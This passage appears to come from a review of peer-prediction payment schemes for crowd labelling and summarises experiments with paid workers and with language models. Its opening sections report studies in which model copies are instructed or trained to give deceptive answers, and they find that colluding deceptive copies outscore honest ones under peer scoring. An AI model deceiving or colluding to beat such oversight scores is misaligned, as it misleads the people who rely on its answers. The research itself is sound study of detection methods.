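The pattern has exceptions. In one comparison of an honest and a deceptive copy of a 7-billion-parameter model, the honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, 44% with a 3-billion-parameter expert, and 74% with a 7-billion-parameter expert from the same family. A requester would therefore have to test candidate experts on questions with known answers, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

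Detecting lies is also different from detecting mistakes. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, correct answers tended to get slightly lower peer scores than wrong ones (a correlation of −0.16). A judge of the same size did better (0.24). The peer score's best result, 0.19, came from the 0.5-billion-parameter expert. Averaged by subject, peer scores followed accuracy closely in mathematics (0.80) but had almost no relationship with it in the humanities (0.02), and in general knowledge they tended to be lower where accuracy was higher (−0.56).

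Collusion remains a problem, and the theorems don't cover groups that lie together. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive participant scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or more were deceptive, the deceptive ones scored better. With a much smaller expert, honest participants still scored better when two of the four were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. In another test, with three honest and three deceptive participants from different model families, smaller experts again worked better.

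### Training a model on peer scores

In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues used peer scores to train the model that gave the answers. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer with a high peer score to the one with a low score. The only expert had 135 million parameters. This training restored most of the lost accuracy, and worked better than training on grades from a judge of the expert's size or from one with 7 billion parameters.

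The answers came from four copies of a model, only one of which was instructed to deceive, so a score that merely picked out the unusual answer might also have worked. The researchers also calculated the scores before this training began, so the model, unlike a paid worker who sees a new score after every batch, could not try out answers and learn which false ones scored well.

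## Experiments and observations with paid workers

Only trials with paid workers can show whether people respond to a payment rule by working harder, losing interest or finding a way to cheat.

### Whether bonuses improve the work

The simplest experiments use tasks with known answers, so that researchers can pay for correct work and measure whether quality improves. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, ran randomised experiments of this kind on Mechanical Turk. Bonuses for good work raised quality on some tasks but not others, and changing the standard for earning a bonus made little difference. They concluded that bonuses help only on tasks where more effort produces better work.

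The size of a bonus may matter less than whether there is one. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, found that size alone changed neither quality nor effort. But when workers did two tasks of the same kind in a row, they worked harder and better on the second if its bonus was higher than the first, and less hard and less well if it was lower. In the large experiment in *Motivation and incentives in an online labor market*, paying for performance made people produce much more, but a high rate did no better than a low one.

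These results are a problem for a requester who wants to learn the best bonus over many rounds. Liu and Chen's methods assume that a given bonus always produces the same effort. If workers compare each bonus with the last one, a five-cent bonus may produce more careful work after a two-cent bonus than after a ten-cent one. Hu and colleagues' simulated workers kept trying after the requester paid a high bonus for a few rounds and then cut it, but real workers may react to the cut itself.

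### The candy game

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled online experiment on how people behave under a peer prediction rule. Almost 2,000 Mechanical Turk workers played a game about Halloween. A group of children visits a house, which is equally likely to be one of two types. At one type, 20% of the candies are M&M's and the rest are gummy bears. At the other, 70% are M&M's. Each child secretly gets one candy (the signal) and tells a clown which kind it was (the report). The clown pays each child according to what all of them claim.

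The researchers told players that they could claim either candy and that the clown couldn't check. In the four conditions with peer prediction, groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds with the same partners. They couldn't talk, but after each round they saw a summary of the others' claims. Everyone earned $1 plus a bonus equal to their average reward per round, which could range from 10 cents to $1.50. In a fifth condition, players played alone and got 90 cents a round whatever they claimed.

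Honesty was an equilibrium under all four peer rules. The rules differed in what they paid players who all made the same claim.

| Rule | Games that ended with coordinated claims | Games that ended in honesty | Honest players |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 for matching on M&M's, $1.20 for matching on gummy bears | 46% on M&M's | about 5% | about 15% throughout |
| $1.50 for matching on either | 36% on gummy bears | under 4% | 32% at the start |
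| Identical claims are not an equilibrium | under 5%, three against one | none | 20% throughout |
| Identical claims pay only 15 cents | under 2% on M&M's | none | 16% throughout |
| Flat 90 cents, playing alone | – | – | two-thirds throughout |

A player who got an M&M and claims an M&M could be honest or could be claiming M&M's every time, so a single claim isn't enough to identify a player's strategy. Gao, Mao and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model in which each player follows one of four strategies and occasionally switches. A simpler method, which checked whether a group's claims matched an equilibrium from some round until the end, gave almost the same results.

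Under the first rule, only 8% of games started with everyone claiming M&M's. Players who settled on that claim did well. Rewards under this rule averaged $1.13 a round, compared with 91 cents for a fully honest group, so the clown paid about a quarter more and got much worse information.

Under the second rule, a small share of players who always claim the same candy is enough to make honesty pay less than joining them. Two honest players match 63% of the time. If both partners are honest, a third player earns 98 cents a round by being honest and 87 cents by always claiming gummy bears, the slightly more common candy. If one partner always claims gummy bears, the third player earns 93 cents by being honest and $1.19 by doing the same as that partner. In a large crowd with randomly chosen peers, always claiming gummy bears would start to pay better than honesty once about 15% of the crowd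 did it. In the exit survey, some players wrote that they had coordinated on gummy bears after realising that other players were more likely to get them.

The last two peer rules need groups of four, because they compare each player with all the others and pay most for agreeing with some but not all of them. These rules stopped players from settling on identical claims but didn't make them honest. Under the third rule, more than half the players followed a strategy close to tossing a coin, perhaps because they couldn't work out what the payment table rewarded. Neither the proofs nor the simulations predicted this. The proofs show that honesty can be an equilibrium, and the simulated crowds under a similar rule drifted towards giving almost the same answer.

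Flat pay did best by a wide margin, but the experiment's design favored it. Honest and false claims each took one click, so players could not save effort by lying. Players on flat pay also had no partners and saw nobody else's claims, so they had neither a reason nor a chance to imitate others. Even so, about a third of them were not consistently honest. In the model, one of this group's four strategies was to claim the opposite candy nearly every time.

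### Counting with a misleading hint

In *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014) tested payment rules on a more tedious job. Mechanical Turk workers counted the cameras, phones and binoculars visible in a photograph of a crowd. The right answer was 34. Some workers first read that earlier images had contained 60 devices on average, a hint meant to pull their answers toward 60. Others read the same sentence with the figure 34, and others got no hint.

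The experiment compared five payment schemes. The first three were a flat five cents, a vague promise of four cents extra for a "reasonable count", and four cents extra for coming within one of another worker's count. The other two came from the theory. A simplified peer truth serum, which pays more for matching on an unexpected answer, gave workers one cent for a match close to the hinted number and six cents for any other match. The last scheme was a version of Prelec's Bayesian truth serum. The table shows how far the workers' average count was from 34.

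| Payment | No hint | Hint of 60 | Hint of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat 5 cents | 1.07 | 5.63 | 2.94 |
| Flat 1 cent | 0.15 | 2.84 | 4.26 |
| Vague bonus | 2.25 | 6.66 | 9.10 |
| Bonus for matching a peer | 0.35 | 3.34 | 2.42 |
| Peer truth serum | – | 0.80 | 2.17 |
| Bayesian truth serum | 7.23 | 11.74 | 8.16 |

With the misleading hint, the peer truth serum reduced the error by about 85% compared with a flat five cents (p = 0.009). The evidence that it beat the plain matching bonus was weaker (p = 0.06).

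The result for the flat payment of one cent makes these figures harder to interpret. Paying a fifth as much halved the error caused by the misleading hint, which theories of effort would not predict. The researchers offered one scheme at a time, in batches of 50 tasks, so that workers couldn't compare offers. Different people therefore worked under each scheme, and some of the differences in the table may come from who happened to be online. The measure also misses individual carelessness, because a count that is ten too high cancels one that is ten too low.

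The peer truth serum may also have worked as a second hint. A worker who reads that an answer near 60 pays one cent and any other matching answer pays six has a reason to avoid 60 even without counting more carefully. The requester also has to know which wrong answer workers are likely to give, which Faltings and colleagues knew because they had planted it.

The Bayesian truth serum did worst, probably because people found it confusing to predict other workers' answers as well as give their own. Under it, 28.5% of workers found the task difficult, compared with 9% under the other schemes, and 78% found the instructions clear, compared with 95%.

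### Graded quizzes and reported walks

A later version of the peer truth serum doesn't require an estimate of the likely bias. It measures how common each answer is on similar tasks and subtracts a fixed amount from each score, so a worker who gives every task the same answer earns nothing on average. For example, a match on an answer that makes up a quarter of all reports earns 4 − 1 = 3 points, and a mismatch loses one point.

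Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016), in *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum*, tested the serum on students in an artificial intelligence course in Lausanne, who marked one another's quizzes for bonus points. The students had the correct solutions, so marking required care more than skill. The researchers split them into three groups, which rotated between a constant reward, a reward for matching a peer, and the peer truth serum. They added one point to every serum score so that nobody could lose points. The match in the example would therefore earn four points and a mismatch nothing. They then compared the students' marks with those of the teaching assistants.

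In the first two quizzes, each student marked four partial solutions, and the researchers found no significant difference between the schemes. For the third quiz, they had each student mark ten.

| Reward in the third quiz | Students | Wrong marks |
|---|---|---|
| Peer truth serum | 16 | 6.9% |
| Matching a peer | 16 | 10.5% |
| Constant | 14 | 12.0% |

Each student gave roughly 25 to 30 marks, so the difference between the serum and the constant reward is one or two marks per student. The p-value is 0.03 against matching and just under 0.05 against the constant reward. The researchers ran the same comparison three times, changing the workload after two null results. A standard correction for three attempts would require a p-value below 0.017, which neither result meets. The direction is encouraging, but an experiment with 46 students working for course credit is weak evidence about a paid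 crowd.

A much larger trial found less. Timko, Niederstadt and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive Mechanism Design for Responsible Data Governance*, recruited 691 people in Germany through the platform Clickworker and asked them to walk or run lightly for 15 to 20 minutes, record it with a phone app and type in seven measurements, such as distance, pace and calories burned. Everyone earned €1.05 and had a chance of winning €50. For 90 people, the chance was the same whatever they typed. For 501, it depended on a peer score, which grouped people by their other measurements and rewarded an entry that was more common in that group than in the whole crowd. Another 100 had to send a screenshot as proof, and the researchers used their data as a stand-in for the truth.

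The full data showed no significant difference between the peer score and the fixed chance (p = 0.80). Some entries were absurd, including one of 283,500 calories for a short walk. After the researchers removed extreme entries, about a fifth of each unchecked group, the peer-scored data were slightly closer to the checked data than the fixed-chance data were, by 0.07 standard deviations (p = 0.054). They calculate that a conclusive test of an effect this small would need about 1,800 people per group.

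Removing the absurd entries also removes the most careless cheaters, who were almost equally common in both groups. A peer score that deterred careless cheating should have made them rarer. About 80% of the people offered the fixed chance took part, compared with about 60% of those offered the peer score, so the groups may have differed from the start. Niklas Lehmann's review, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, counts both the student trial and this one as small but significant improvements, which is more than Timko and colleagues report.

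### Why the outcomes differ

Faltings and colleagues objected that the candy game took no significant effort and that playing it repeatedly with the same people is far from normal crowd work. Someone who counts cameras once never learns what the others answered, so they have nothing to coordinate on. Lehmann adds that a game in which honesty takes no effort favours flat pay, because paying for agreement is mainly meant to compensate workers for their effort.

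But many labelling jobs last for weeks. A worker who labels thousands of images and sees the bonus after each batch has more time to learn than the candy players, who needed about five minutes. Drawing peers at random from a large crowd would slow the learning, but given the 15% figure, it wouldn't take many constant answerers before others gained by joining them.

The payment rules also differed. The candy game used rules that score one task at a time, and theorists already knew that honesty may not be the best-paid equilibrium under such rules. The student trial and the fitness trial used rules under which, in theory, a crowd can't earn more by agreeing on one answer than by being honest, but those trials were short and gave people little chance to discover other strategies that might pay. None of these experiments combines tedious work, many rounds and a rule that subtracts chance agreement,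 as a requester would.

Flat pay on a real platform also differs from the fixed wage in the theory. On Mechanical Turk, requesters can reject work, and workers with too many rejections can lose access to the platform. Gao, Mao and colleagues had to take care to convince workers that a false claim in the game would not count against them. The models leave out this reason to be careful, which may be why fixed pay does better in experiments than in theory.

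### Experiments that measured effort

The most direct evidence that peer payments can increase effort comes from an experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, published in 2022, which Lehmann describes. Participants guessed which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the "true" one. They could draw a marble from the true box to improve their guess, but each draw required an extra, unpaid task. One group received flat pay. A second earned money for a correct guess. A third earned money through a Bayesian market, in which people bet on how many others will give a certain answer and nobody checks the truth. The researchers explained the payments in full but did not tell participants that honesty was the best strategy.

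The people paid for correct guesses did the most extra tasks, those in the Bayesian market did fewer, and those on flat pay did the fewest. Drawing more marbles led to better guesses. So a payment that depends only on other people's answers increased effort, though by less than a payment based on the truth. The puzzle had two possible answers and known odds, which makes it easier to reason about than an ordinary labelling job.

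Rewarding workers for agreeing with a trusted group seems to work nearly as well as rewarding them for being right. In a study by Karger and others, 1,284 people recruited through Prolific made forecasts. Some earned money for being right, some for coming close to the predictions of a separate team of highly skilled forecasters, and some got no reward for accuracy. Both rewards significantly improved accuracy, and the difference between them was not significant. The two rewarded groups also spent about the same time and consulted about the same number of sources. Lehmann objects that the participants probably took the skilled team as a stand-in for the truth. Most requesters have no such team, and workers who score one another have to trust that the others are trying.

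In a 2020 study by Mandal and others, workers on Mechanical Turk made forecasts under four payment schemes, including a version of correlated agreement. The task was too hard for them, and pay can't draw out knowledge that people don't have. Forecasts in all four groups were worse than random guesses, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the schemes.

Faltings and colleagues mention an experiment in which Huang and Fu asked workers to count the nouns in a list of 30 English words. Bonuses for matching a randomly chosen peer improved accuracy more than bonuses for matching the correct answer. The possible answers were about equally likely, so workers had no popular answer to guess.

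### Telling workers that honesty pays

Many studies of the Bayesian truth serum tell people that they will earn most by telling the truth, without explaining how the payment works. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method, because it works through what people believe about the payment rule and would work the same way if there were no rule. He says it improves honesty slightly but reliably.

Weaver and Prelec asked people which names they recognised on a list that included some invented ones. Paying for each name recognised made people claim more of the invented ones. Also telling them that honest answers earn more removed almost all of that effect. In another of their experiments, people who didn't have to pay said they would give 77% of their earnings to charity, while people who had to pay gave 44%. People who didn't have to pay but were told that honest answers earn more said 47%. This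 statement had less effect in a study by Barrage and Lee, where 40% of students voted for a real donation and 81% for an imaginary one. With the statement, 66% voted for the imaginary one.

These results provide little evidence about the rule itself. One of Weaver and Prelec's experiments is a better test, because the participants heard no such statement and only saw their scores after each question. They claimed to recognize fewer invented names as the survey went on, which suggests that they learned something from their scores.

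If a requester also promises labellers that honesty will earn them the most, the promise may be false, because honesty is best under these rules only if the other workers are honest too. In at least one study Lehmann reviews, honest participants did not earn the most on average. He warns that people who find this out may stop trusting instructions. A labeller who compares bonuses with colleagues for a month might notice, though someone answering a one-off survey rarely will.

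### Workers who talk, and questions they recognise

Proofs and experiments usually assume that workers don't communicate. Gao, Mao and colleagues write that workers on Mechanical Turk communicate constantly on several large forums. Workers also review requesters on Turkopticon and use another service for alerts about requesters' activities. To keep the candy game out of these conversations, the researchers watched the forums, announced their presence there, answered questions quickly and let each person play only once. An ordinary requester has neither the time nor the wish to do this. The players still coordinated, using only a summary of past claims.

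The researchers' account is mainly about protecting experiments, since workers may give away details of a task without meaning to, or guess wrongly about its purpose and pass the guess on. It also shows that workers could use forums to agree on false labels, so a requester shouldn't rely on proofs that assume workers have no contact. The account doesn't show that workers do this, and many of these communities have rules against spoiling research data.

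Workers also return to tasks they have seen before. Faltings and colleagues offered their photograph to one group after another and discarded answers from anyone who had already done the count. By the last groups, up to half the workers had seen an earlier version. Gold questions can become familiar in the same way. Questions with certain answers cost money to write, so requesters reuse them, and regular workers can learn to recognize them and take care only on those. A requester who sees high scores on old gold questions therefore can't tell whether workers are careful on every question or only on the ones they recognize.

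Faltings and colleagues point out that gold questions, even when nobody recognises them, catch workers who always cut corners but miss those who do so now and then. Suppose a worker is 90% accurate with effort but guesses on three out of ten yes-or-no tasks, and so is 78% accurate overall. If the requester requires at least eight right answers on ten gold questions, this worker passes 62% of the time, compared with 93% for a worker who always makes an effort.

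### How many workers use language models

Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Veselovsky and others, which found that as many as 40% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models to summarise texts. The figure is out of date, since it comes from the first year in which chatbots were widely available. It also comes from one platform and from a writing task, the kind of work people can most easily hand over to a chatbot. It can't be applied to labelling, where using a model saves less effort per task. The measurement is also hard to repeat for labels, because there is no text to examine.

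Language models also limit how far the older experiments apply. Gao, Mao and colleagues thought that players on flat pay were honest because honesty was the easiest choice. For a worker who labels comments today, the easiest choice may be to paste each one into a chatbot. A new version of their candy game would have to include that option.

### Systems that run on agreement

The ESP game, in which players scored points for giving a picture the same label, is the oldest large system of this kind. Much as the theory of output agreement predicts, its players learned to type very common words, because those were the easiest to match. The designers responded by banning words that had become too common for a picture and by giving each player a new random partner for every picture. These changes made collusion harder and drew out more specific labels. Lehmann notes that, even with the bans, a player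 who recognizes an Iberian lynx will still type "lynx" if they doubt that their partner knows the difference.

*Swissnoise* (Garcin and Faltings, 2014) compared peer prediction with prediction markets on a public polling platform. In a prediction market, people trade bets on an event and the price serves as a forecast. The two methods performed similarly. The comparison is useful because peer prediction, unlike a prediction market, can also pay for opinions on questions whose answers will never be known.

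Two experiments tested markets that pay traders according to market prices, without using the outcome. In Ahlstrom-Vij's experiment, traders estimated the share of black balls in an urn, and these markets were as accurate as ordinary ones, which pay according to the outcome. But few participants passed a test of whether they understood the rules, so they may have traded as if their pay depended on the true share. In a smaller study by Slamka and others, with 78 people, the markets that paid by price did slightly worse than the ordinary market and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

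Online courts such as Kleros use agreement to settle disputes. Jurors put up a deposit, and those who vote with the final majority gain at the expense of those who don't, which resembles the rewards and penalties that Chen and Golab analyse. Voting records can show how often jurors agree, how many return and how much they earn, but not whether the verdicts were right, because agreement would be high whether jurors judged carefully or guessed the popular verdict. To tell the two apart, someone would have to slip in cases with known answers or have experts decide a random sample again.

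Macsim (2026), in a thesis at Delft University of Technology, writes that research papers and dataset documentation disclose very little about how workers were paid. Without that information, researchers can't use past labelling projects as natural experiments on how payment rules affect label quality.
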